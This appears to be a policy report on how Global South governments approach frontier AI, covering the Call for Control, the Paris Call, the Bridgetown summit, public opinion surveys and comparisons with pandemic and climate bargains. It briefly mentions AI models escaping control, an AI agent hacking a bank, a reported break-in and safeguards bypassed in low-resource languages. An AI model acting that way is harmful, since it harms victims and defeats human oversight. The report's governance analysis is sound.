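| Bridgetown Call to Action, November 2026 | Investment in AI capacity in the Global South | Access | Issued by the summit |

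### What governments agreed on capacity

China proposed the 2024 resolution, and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it. The General Assembly encouraged richer countries to help poorer ones with technology and training, and called for a non-discriminatory business environment for AI. China had its own reason to want such an environment, because American export controls limit which chips it can buy. The resolution covers only civilian AI and does not require rich countries to provide any help.

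In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, whose forty independent experts assess research but do not tell governments what to do. It also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting for all states, companies and campaigners. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the meeting's proposed themes include high-performance computing for developing countries, open AI models, and safe and trustworthy AI.

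The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of those countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica, 2026). Their presence only partly met a demand for inclusion, because the Dialogue makes no rules.

*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars in EJIL: Talk!, looked for common ground in delegations' submitted statements. Many delegations wanted some coordination of rules but said very little about which forum should keep AI development from threatening peace and security. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law, but the Group of 77 and China, the bloc for which Uruguay has spoken on AI, did not. The paper found that one recurring theme, universal access to the technology and the ability to set conditions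 on that access, might produce real commitments.

This is fairly good evidence of what most governments want, because they chose what to put in their statements. But capacity was already on the agenda, and the delegations met two months before the developers issued their own warnings in September.

The Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. Child protection stood out among its themes, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The Center also says that including everyone makes the Dialogue legitimate but tends to limit its results to what nobody opposes. New co-chairs will try to reach "common understandings" at the second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

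Contributions to a fund would test rich governments' support for capacity-building better than another resolution, because they can join a consensus without spending anything. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, which Congo's prime minister supports.

Such a fund could also reduce severe risks. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, cited World Bank figures of 500 computer incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. A team that can trace an ordinary hacker would also help against an escaped frontier model. Language testing could reduce risk too. According to allAfrica, the scientific panel's November brief recommends that countries test AI in their own languages, because models can be less safe in many of them,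 from African languages to Caribbean creoles. A government could do both without asking any developer to slow down.

### Who signed in 2023 and 2024

Support for controlling frontier AI once looked broader. In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit. Infosecurity Magazine's *28 Countries Sign Bletchley Declaration on Responsible Development of AI* lists the United States, China, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia among them, and the UK government also listed India, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates.

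The endorsers acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to study the risks together. SecurityWeek noted at the time that they proposed no way to regulate AI development. Access came up even there, when China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, called on countries to share knowledge and make AI technologies available.

Six months later, in Seoul, ministers were more specific, agreeing that "severe risks could be posed" by a model that helped terrorists or other non-state groups develop chemical or biological weapons. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists 27 countries and the EU as signatories, including India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Rwanda, but not Brazil or China.

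India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia had therefore all acknowledged the danger by 2024, yet none was among the first signatories of the Call for Control in 2026. They may have lost interest, or their earlier signatures may never have meant much. All the Bletchley endorsers had attended the summit, where refusing to sign would have attracted more attention than signing. The United States also supported both earlier texts, so signing them did not risk offending it.

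Only nine of the 27 countries that signed in Seoul were among the 20 initial signatories of the Call for Control. American opposition to global AI governance might explain part of that drop, but probably not all of it. Britain, France and Japan were also missing from the initial list, yet all three signed the Paris Call seven weeks later without the United States.

### The Call for Control

The Call began with warnings from inside the industry. In early September Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly warned about the speed of AI development. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, responded that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He was already in close contact with other leaders, and the Call came out five days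 after the article.

The signatories want companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, report serious incidents to one another and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

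The demand for testing is a weak form of restraint. The part about expertise is a demand for access, though of a kind that would help states enforce limits. The threshold clause comes closest to restricting development. A threshold might be, for example, the point at which a model can do most of the work of designing its successor. But under the Call, crossing it would lead only to a meeting, and a developer could keep training in the meantime. It is also unclear who would make the testing mandatory, since the signatories asked companies to do it instead of promising to require it in their own laws.

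*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries. There are more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission on 22 September. By 20 November the total was 32 states and the Commission, according to Global Issues. France was not among the first to sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. It is unclear whether France, India, Brazil, Nigeria or Saudi Arabia is among the twelve states that joined later.

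The original 20 countries include Canada, Australia and 11 European states. The other seven are Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the Emirates. These seven have about half of the group's roughly 490 million people, so the Call is not just a project of rich Western allies. Still, India has about three times as many people as all 20 countries combined.

The 20 countries have about 6 percent of the world's people and 15 percent of its economic output, so they would miss both 20 percent thresholds in the draft agreement for middle powers on LessWrong, even if they were willing to impose its penalties. They include the Netherlands, whose chipmaking machines every frontier developer depends on, but the Dutch government's signature does not commit it to using those machines as leverage.

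### The Security Council and the rise in speeches

France chaired the Security Council's meeting on the risks of frontier AI two days after the Call came out. Guterres warned that day that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). He said that governments could not ignore people working on the technology who believed its development was moving faster than their understanding of the risks.

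The members disagreed about limits on frontier AI, and Pakistan warned against gatekeeping. The meeting brought loss of control before the Security Council, the one UN body that can bind every state. However, the Council would have to pass a resolution to use that power, and the United States or China could veto it.

Interest in AI was also rising among the rest of the UN's members. Global Issues quotes Gill's figure of 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week in September, compared with three in 2017. Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the debate, counted 128 delegations, up from five in 2022. Gill's count may be higher because it includes leaders who mentioned AI at events that week other than the main debate.

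Both counts show the same trend. If they are about right, the number hardly changed between 2017 and 2022, then grew about 25-fold in four years. But a leader who raises a concern about AI may be worried about jobs, deepfakes or falling behind. Even if all 32 signatories of the Call were among Gill's 135, more than three-quarters of the leaders who brought up AI had not signed it two months later.

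### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron gathered around 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Unlike the Call for Control, it was signed by companies, so developers themselves made promises in it.

The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They single out loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to warn one another about serious incidents. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers and recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. That last point is a demand for protection, and it matters most to countries that buy AI from abroad.

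Developers promise to build mechanisms that can shut down a model they control, "including during training and internal use", according to the text published by the Government of the Netherlands. This goes further than Brazil's AI bill, which exempts what companies do before a system reaches the market. But the developers do not promise to use these mechanisms at any particular level of danger. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that the signatories set no shared risk limits, and reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Call lacks enforcement power.

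All signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have set or recognised. The national authorities for OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and the United States did not sign. If the US government sets no standard, the companies would have to comply only with the standards of countries where they sell their models.

The published lists of signatories changed within a day, and the totals have changed since.

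| Date | Governments | Companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | 6 | 10 | Canada's prime minister |
| 10 November | 9 | 9 | Dutch government |
| 20 November | 17 | 10 | Global Issues |
| 23 November | 18 leaders | 11 AI leaders | Macron |

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first six governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Macron's 18 leaders could still come from 17 states if two were from the same country, as two were from Finland in September.

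The texts also differ slightly. The Dutch and French versions include verification among the urgent needs, but the Canadian version does not mention it. Verification would let one country check whether another's developers are keeping their word, so its absence would matter if this were a treaty.

Sierra Leone is the poorest country on the Dutch list and the only African one. Some of the states that joined later may be poor too, but the first nine states support the objection that restraint is mainly a concern of rich countries. Google, Meta and China did not sign. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions but did not sign.

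### How Bridgetown joined the two aims

Two weeks later, on 23 November, Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. UN officials expected about 150 participants, and more than 250 attended, according to a Chinese state news report, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). The organisers left out military uses of AI and planned no negotiated text, which made it easier to put safety and capacity on the same programme. One roundtable was about access, inclusion and languages.

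Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that can't understand or regulate AI systems can't protect its people. She also said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Three proposals from the summit combined the two aims.

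The first, a demand for restraint, was support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Mottley reported that participants had urged this. They probably meant the Call for Control, since Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded that call.

The second was for governments, businesses and foundations to give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips. This is a demand for access. The pools would also help with restraint if the sponsors reserved part of each one for evaluators to test models, but Xinhua mentions no such condition.

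Mottley made the third proposal in a public conversation with Guterres. When asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier model in an emergency, she said it had to be "a condition of the sale" that a buyer could end its use. She also agreed that a laboratory should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank in Barbados. Both are demands for protection. The switch would stop a model in Barbados but not elsewhere.

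A right to switch off a model would still be useful. In June 2026 the American government showed that it could cut off foreign buyers, and Mottley's condition would let buyers switch the model off themselves. But this right would not protect the bank in the example from an agent that broke in from abroad, because nobody in Barbados would have bought the agent and there would be no contract to cancel. Compensation could do more to reduce catastrophe risk, because a developer that had to pay for damage in every country would have a financial reason to be careful. That reason would be weak in the worst case, since no company could pay for a catastrophe.

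Barbados has about 280,000 people, so a developer would lose little by refusing its clause. The fifteen members of the Caribbean Community could all insist on the same clause, but together they have fewer than 20 million people. The clause would need support from a large buyer such as India, which has negotiated for reliable access to American models and might want to control its own off switch.

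Mottley called safety and inclusion inseparable, but nobody at the summit made either access to chips or support for limits conditional on the other. In Xinhua's account, the formal Bridgetown Call to Action asks governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, while human control appears only among the points that Mottley said participants had raised. That suggests capacity had the stronger position, but Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency, and China prefers to talk about capacity.

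To continue the work on safety, Guterres asked states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support to help every country implement it. He also said that AI models must not develop faster than people's capacity to control their safety, which would be a strong demand for restraint if a government made it. Gill described the framework more modestly, as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions, and not as a treaty or regulation. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to collect states' responses.

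### What the signatures cost and whether developers changed course

Signing these texts has required very little of governments. The capacity resolutions do not oblige anyone to pay, and the American and Chinese governments could both endorse the Bletchley Declaration. The Call for Control carried a small risk of annoying Washington, which the Gulf signatories had particular reason to consider. The Paris Call may require some work from states with their own AI companies. France and Canada accepted that, but their best-known developers, Mistral and Cohere, also signed, so neither government was imposing anything on a reluctant company.

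The refusals suggest that signing had drawbacks for some. If the Paris Call had no consequences, Google and Meta could have signed it for the good publicity. They may have objected to particular clauses, such as the one on the dangers of removing safeguards from open models, or preferred not to sign something their own government had declined.

The developers who did sign accepted less than governments had asked for in September. The Call for Control demands mandatory testing and "sufficient access" for evaluators. In the Paris Call, developers promise to support independent evaluation where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets outsiders test its models could keep that promise without changing what it does. The shutdown mechanisms are most likely to require new work, especially for models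 a company uses only internally, but some signatories may already have had them.

No developer is known to have delayed, weakened or withheld a model because of any of these texts. Such a case would also be hard to recognise. Støre and other leaders acted after people at the laboratories warned them, and Amodei had proposed a slower pace before the Call for Control came out. If a company that signed the Paris Call slowed down next year, its own worries would explain the decision at least as well as pressure from Norway or Kenya.

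By the three-step test, the signatories have made demands openly but have not yet offered or withheld anything to get them met. In his video message to Bridgetown, Macron argued that governments should withhold market access from companies until they agree to the principles of the Paris Call. A government could impose this condition on Google and Meta without Washington's consent, and the EU's market is large enough for them to care.

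But the principles are vague enough that a company could agree to them and change nothing. The condition would restrain companies only if governments specified which tests a model must pass and kept models that failed off the market. The EU already requires evaluations of the most capable models by law, so the condition would make the most difference in signatory countries outside it, such as Canada, Japan and Bahrain. None has announced that it will adopt Macron's idea.

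## Why catastrophe risk ranks low: interest, information or means

India, Brazil, the Gulf states and most African governments have asked mainly for access, inclusion or protection, and none of them has used its leverage to demand limits on frontier AI. One explanation is interest, in that they know about the danger but value growth more. Another is a lack of information, because many governments have had no place in the debate and few officials who could follow it. The third is a lack of means. A government may care about catastrophe but do nothing because it thinks it cannot affect developers.

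The three explanations lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | If evidence of danger grows | If access improves |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | Little change until the danger outweighs the expected growth | Less support for restraint, because the state gains more from progress |
| Information | More demands for restraint, first from governments that can judge the evidence | More demands if access includes evaluators and early sight of models, no change if it means only chips |
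| Means | More worried speeches, but no threats or offers | More demands if the state becomes an important customer or host, fewer if it comes to depend on one supplier |

If interest explains the low ranking, the amount of evidence needed to change a country's priorities depends on how much the country gains from AI. In the extended version of Jones's model, a poor country that received two-fifths of the growth would switch from seeking access to reducing risk once it put the yearly risk of extinction above 1.3 percent.

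### What the public worries about

Surveys are a rough check on the first explanation, because governments answer at least partly to their publics. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 37 countries. Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people between February and June 2026, according to *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026).

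Pew asks people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The figures here come from *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a summary by the Russian news agency APN. In Brazil 52 percent were mainly concerned, the same share as in the United States. In Nigeria 25 percent were mainly excited and a smaller share mainly concerned, so about half or more were neither. In Bangladesh excitement also outweighed concern, but only 10 percent were mainly excited, so some 80 percent had no clear leaning. Many of these people may not have made up their minds about AI.

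The figures for India and Kenya are a year older. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 28,333 adults in 24 countries and a separate American sample. Interviewers spoke to people face to face in India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, which helps include people a phone or online poll would miss. Only 19 percent of Indians were mainly concerned about AI, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The South African site IT-Online reports that 12 percent of people in Kenya had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 53 percent in Japan.

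Gallup, which also polled 37 countries, found that more adults felt positive about AI than negative in 34 of them (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*), whereas in most of Pew's countries more people were concerned than excited. The difference is probably due largely to the questions, since someone can like AI overall and still worry about its growing role in daily life. Both organisations found more worry in rich or Western countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) describes high levels of worry in the West, even though optimism outweighed concern across Gallup's sample.

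People in the Gulf, India and Nigeria trust AI more than people in advanced economies do, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*. People in emerging economies are also more likely to consider existing safeguards adequate, even when the researchers control for age and education. People who think the safeguards are adequate have little reason to demand more. But opinion can change quickly. Stanford HAI found that nervousness about AI rose by 14 percentage points in India between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise in any country surveyed, while excitement rose by only 2.

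General worry about AI is weak evidence of worry about catastrophe, though. A Brazilian who is concerned about AI in daily life may be thinking of a lost job or a faked video. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a poll by the British firm Public First that asked people to rank AI development against other worries, but worry about AI development could also cover many dangers. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a tally of published polls, separates catastrophe from loss of control. Irta-fax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), from a Ukrainian news site, reports on a poll about pausing the development of more powerful AI.

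| Subject of the question | Where pollsters asked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI in daily life (Pew, 2026) | 37 countries, including Brazil and Nigeria | 52% mainly concerned in Brazil; more excitement than concern in Nigeria |
| Top concerns for the next five years (Public First) | 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Nigeria and South Africa | Just over a third included AI |
| Extinction or catastrophe (Ready Research's tally) | 10 countries | 49% agreement |
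| Superintelligence and loss of control (Ready Research's tally) | 10 countries | 62% agreement |
| Pausing more powerful AI (September 2026) | Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States | About half in favour |

The tally combines answers to differently worded questions, so its percentages are rough. The poll on a pause did not cover any country whose government has asked mainly for access, so it is unclear whether Indians, Kenyans or Emiratis would support a slowdown. Western answers are a poor guide to their views.

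The hopes people express also seem compatible with restraint. The charity Restless Development and researchers at Makerere and Cambridge universities surveyed young adults in ten countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria. Nearly 80 percent expected AI to improve their education, according to the South African site Stuff. Today's models can already tutor, so a pause in frontier development need not disappoint them. These surveys suggest that people in most of these countries see a lot to gain from AI. But the interest explanation also requires that people, or their governments, would accept a risk of catastrophe in return, and none of these surveys asked about that.

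### Who takes part and who can test a model

Attendance at the UN supports the information explanation. About two-thirds of the countries at the Global Dialogue in July 2026, 111 in all, were new to any discussion on AI. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN's advisory body on AI, looked at a sample of international efforts to govern the technology and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none. Some of these efforts choose their members, so a country may be absent because it wasn't invited.

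But India, Brazil, Nigeria, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had all endorsed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, so they have known the argument for three years. A lack of information can explain the silence of a first-time participant, but it can explain the silence of these six only if their officials heard the warning and had no way to judge it.

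That is possible, because people who can test a frontier model are much scarcer than seats at a conference. When governments founded an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, Kenya was the only African member, and no Latin American or Gulf state belonged. India announced its own institute two months later. The UN is also setting up a network for AI capacity building, to which 14 countries had nominated institutions by February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. They include Brazil, India, Kenya, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. But a nomination does not show that an institution can test a model for dangerous abilities.

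The UN's scientific panel on AI is supposed to narrow this gap. The General Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The South Centre (2026), a research body run by developing countries, expects the panel to help all countries deal with AI on an equal footing. According to The Next Web (2026), the panel warned in its first report that poorer nations may be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on. Developers still carry out many safety assessments themselves.

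In September the panel published a brief on AI agents, software that carries out tasks by itself. According to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), Yoshua Bengio said loss of control requires a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three were present in the Hugging Face break-in. Every UN member could read this assessment, whether or not it had its own institute.

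In its November brief on capacity, the panel advises countries to choose technology that fits their problems, resources and priorities. Results depend on data, suitable computing power, skills, working practices and institutions. Data has the most uses of these but attracts the least investment, according to Xinhua. Adapting an open language model takes only a modest sum, rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. The UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, adds that systems built for particular tasks in health and farming have already brought documented benefits.

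The brief also reports that users can get around a model's protections more easily in some languages with little training data. A safeguard that fails in such a language could fail for anyone, because an attacker who does not speak it can use a translation program. A government that wrote tests with native speakers, as the panel recommends, might discover a weakness that the developer had missed and would want to know about.

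The panel is less convincing when it suggests that countries taking these routes can "sidestep many AI risks". They can avoid depending on a foreign supplier or using a model that misunderstands their patients, but running small models at home would not protect them from an engineered disease or an escaped frontier model. They would still need the guardrails on frontier models that the panel also recommends.

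The brief also weakens the interest explanation, because the panel considers the effect of frontier models on national productivity uncertain. If most of the benefit comes from existing or specialised systems, a government that cares only about growth could support limits on frontier AI and lose little growth. Governments that reject limits for the sake of development may be confusing access to AI with progress at the frontier.

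Better evidence will have an effect only if governments accept its source, as Tony Oweke argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence. He thinks a good balance between the two can lead to collective action, as it has on climate change and biodiversity.

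### Whether governments think they can affect developers

Some leaders do say they have little influence. Mia Mottley of Barbados said at the Bridgetown summit that small states "often do not have the opportunity" to share their perspective on rules that affect them, according to allAfrica. She also warned that "the horse has already bolted from the stables". António Guterres told her that power was passing from states to a few companies and individuals, and that institutions such as the UN were not equipped for this. Yet Mottley said that governments willing to regulate and legislate could still rein in the concentration of power.

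Others talk about timing more than influence. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" (Chen 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). He wanted countries to have the chance to seize the technology's opportunities first. This is closer to the interest explanation, because his reason for waiting would apply even if regulation worked.

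If a lack of means were the main obstacle, the states with the most leverage should ask for the most restraint. The record looks almost the opposite. When India hosted the heads of the leading companies in New Delhi, it asked them for usage data and language tests. The Emirates could set conditions on one of the world's largest planned AI campuses but have not publicly asked for any on safety. Bahrain and Sierra Leone, which have little that a developer needs, signed the Paris Call. Brazil forced Meta and X to change their conduct, so its officials have little reason to believe that foreign technology companies ignore them.

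Lack of means explains quite well why Barbados makes no threats, but not why governments with large markets or spare electricity seldom mention catastrophe when they bargain. Even India cannot stop OpenAI from training models, but it could have asked for tests before sale. A government that feels powerless can still say in a speech that it is afraid. Such a speech might annoy a supplier, but many delegations raised AI at the UN in September anyway, often to talk about exclusion or development.

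The autumn of 2026 provided a partial test of all three explanations, because the evidence of danger grew within a few months. Another 12 states signed the Call for Control between September and November, and India's IT minister backed legislation in October. The information explanation predicts both changes. But no government added a threat or an offer, which is what the means explanation predicts. The test is messy, because the American cut-off in June had given governments a separate reason to worry about AI.

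The explanations probably apply to different states. Interest best explains India and the Gulf, which have information and leverage and have used that leverage to secure access. It fits Nigeria less well, because President Tinubu dismissed the fear instead of accepting the risk. Lack of information is most plausible for the 111 newcomers. If that explanation is right, they should say more about loss of control at the second Global Dialogue in May 2027 than they did at the first, even if they have no more chips by then.

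### Present harms and concentrated power as the main danger

Many civil society groups in the Global South see the main danger in how companies already build AI and who controls it, so they would object to the assumption that governments are wrong to rank catastrophe risk low. Two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, made this case to the UN just before the Dialogue in July. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society groups, published the statement with a summary as *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026).

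The coalitions argue that a handful of American and Chinese companies dominate AI, while people in the South supply minerals, land, energy, water and badly paid labour but have no say over the result and receive little of the wealth. In their view, the harm is already happening, and a perfectly safe model would not end it. They want the UN to stop this extraction, hold companies responsible along the whole supply chain, share the value of data fairly and invest in publicly owned computing power.

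They also want to apply the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities from climate diplomacy. All states share a duty, but those that did most to cause the problem, and can best afford to solve it, have to do more. For AI, the United States and China would carry most of the burden. A restraint agreement could apply the principle by limiting the largest developers first.

Raman Jit Singh Chima, APC's global programme director, told the Dialogue in a keynote that AI's development "is not inevitable" (APC, 2026). He pointed out that AI already affects vulnerable people, and that institutions still struggling to govern the internet are now under pressure to move on to AI. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* criticises the UN for treating the spread of AI as inevitable. On this argument, more access can leave poor countries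 more dependent on foreign infrastructure. These critics therefore disagree with their own governments' demand for access at least as much as with campaigners who warn of extinction.

Public opinion gives them some support. In every country Pew surveyed in 2026, more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it. Even in Pakistan, the most hopeful country, only 24 percent expected the gap to narrow.

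Concentrated power and catastrophe are partly the same problem, since the companies that decide how to share AI's benefits also decide how much risk to take. But spreading public computing power widely, which would reduce those companies' power, could also let more organisations build dangerous models, and a publicly owned model could escape control as easily as a private one. The critics are right that safety rules could leave today's leading companies in charge, which is a good reason to write the rules differently, but it does not make a catastrophe less likely.

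Not all campaigners think they have to choose. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records an appeal to stop frontier development, although it is unclear how many signatories come from the Global South. A moratorium would halt both the dangerous research and the race for land, water and chips. But it would leave existing data centres with their present owners, so the coalitions would still have to press most of their other demands.

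## How comparable bargains turned out: virus samples, climate and autonomous weapons

Governments that say little about the dangers of frontier AI have bargained hard over other global dangers. Indonesia withheld bird flu samples in 2007 to get a share of the vaccines. Small island states pressed larger economies to burn less coal and oil. Most of the world's governments now want a treaty on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Brazil helps lead the campaign for that treaty, although on AI in general it has asked mainly for access and inclusion. A government's demands therefore seem to depend at least as much on the danger being negotiated as on which government is negotiating.

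### Indonesia's bird flu samples

By early 2007, H5N1 bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. Indonesia had been sending samples from patients, free of charge, to a World Health Organization (WHO) laboratory network that tracked how the virus was changing and passed suitable strains to vaccine makers. Indonesian officials then learned that an Australian company had made a trial vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Rich countries already had advance contracts for pandemic vaccine, so Indonesians could expect to wait a long time for a vaccine made from their own patients' virus. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sending samples and demanded a share of the benefits.

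Withholding virus samples gave Indonesia strong leverage because flu viruses change quickly and nobody else could supply the strains circulating there. It was also dangerous, because without the samples foreign laboratories could have missed a mutation that let the virus spread easily between people, and Indonesians would have been among the first to die.

After four years of talks, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. The framework is not legally binding, but each vaccine maker that receives viruses from the network signs a binding contract. The company chooses two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine to WHO or reserving that amount at an affordable price. Companies that use the network also together pay about $28 million a year towards preparedness.

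Indonesia therefore meets all three parts of the test: it made a demand, it withheld virus samples, and companies accepted new obligations. Halfway through the talks, a milder flu pandemic in 2009 had shown the delays that the contracts were meant to prevent. WHO eventually delivered 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, but many arrived after the worst was over. There has been no flu pandemic since 2011, so nobody knows whether governments would let the promised doses leave the countries where they were made.

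### The same demand in the Pandemic Agreement

The framework covers only influenza, so it did not help when Covid-19 arrived. Rich countries again bought most of the early vaccine, and by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Developing countries wanted a bargain like Indonesia's for every dangerous pathogen. On 20 May 2025, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding and meant to make the world safer and more equitable. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO, at least half of that as a donation. Low-income and lower-middle-income countries have nearly half of the world's people, so even 20 percent would leave them well short of an equal share.

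The WHO Pandemic Agreement is not in force. WHO member states left the terms for sharing pathogens and benefits to an annex, and no country can sign the agreement until they adopt it. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year to finish the annex. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival proposals from African countries and the European Union. Both include a laboratory network and binding contracts, but they differ over where laboratories should keep samples and data, who may use them, and when a company starts to owe something in return. Negotiators also disagree about whether to write complete contracts into the annex or let WHO negotiate them with each manufacturer later. More than 80 states, many of them African, had submitted draft contracts by December 2025.

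The September talks ended without consensus, though *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some delegates thought positions were converging and saw no reason to rush. Negotiators were still discussing which pathogens to cover and whether to exclude influenza. After another round in November, governments repeated their aim of finishing the annex in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

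Virus samples give countries less leverage than they did in 2007. In 2020 companies began designing Covid-19 vaccines from a genetic sequence that Chinese scientists had posted online, without waiting for a sample. A country that wants payment now has to control a file that anyone can copy, which makes data a difficult subject. Leverage over AI could weaken in the same way if developers learned to train models with fewer chips.

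The Pandemic Agreement also commits countries to watch for outbreaks and try to prevent them, which rich countries particularly wanted. It therefore links safety to access, and so far the dispute over access has delayed the safety measures as well. Neither side has received what it wanted, and the danger of a new pandemic is probably about the same as before. Supporters of linked bargains over AI usually worry about a different outcome, in which states take the access and forget the limits.

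### Island states and the 1.5 °C limit

Small island states had leverage in the UN climate talks because the talks work by consensus, and because an agreement that the most threatened countries rejected would have embarrassed everyone else. They had nothing like Indonesia's virus samples to withhold. They also produce less than 1 percent of the world's greenhouse gases, so they could not slow global warming by cutting their own emissions.

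At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, Tuvalu proposed a binding treaty that would have put obligations on large developing economies as well as rich ones, but China and India objected. Much of Tuvalu lies only a couple of metres above the sea, and it had hardly any industry to give up. India had roughly 300 million people without electricity and generated most of its power from coal. A strict limit on emissions threatened its growth, and Indian negotiators could fairly point out that rich countries had caused most of the warming so far. Their priorities were finance and room for economic growth. The islands wanted finance too, but many of them also needed emissions cuts to survive.

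In Paris in 2015, the islands got part of what they wanted. Governments agreed to hold warming well below 2 °C and to "pursue efforts" to limit it to 1.5 °C. Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, had helped assemble a coalition of poor and rich countries, including the United States and the EU, that pressed for an ambitious agreement. The islands also won recognition of losses from climate change, but governments stated that this gave nobody a right to compensation.

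India and other large developing countries remained free to grow their economies, because each country sets its own emissions target and faces no penalty for missing it. In Copenhagen, rich countries promised developing countries $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, but they first reached that sum in 2022. In 2024 governments set a new goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, although developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion. India rejected the outcome as too little.

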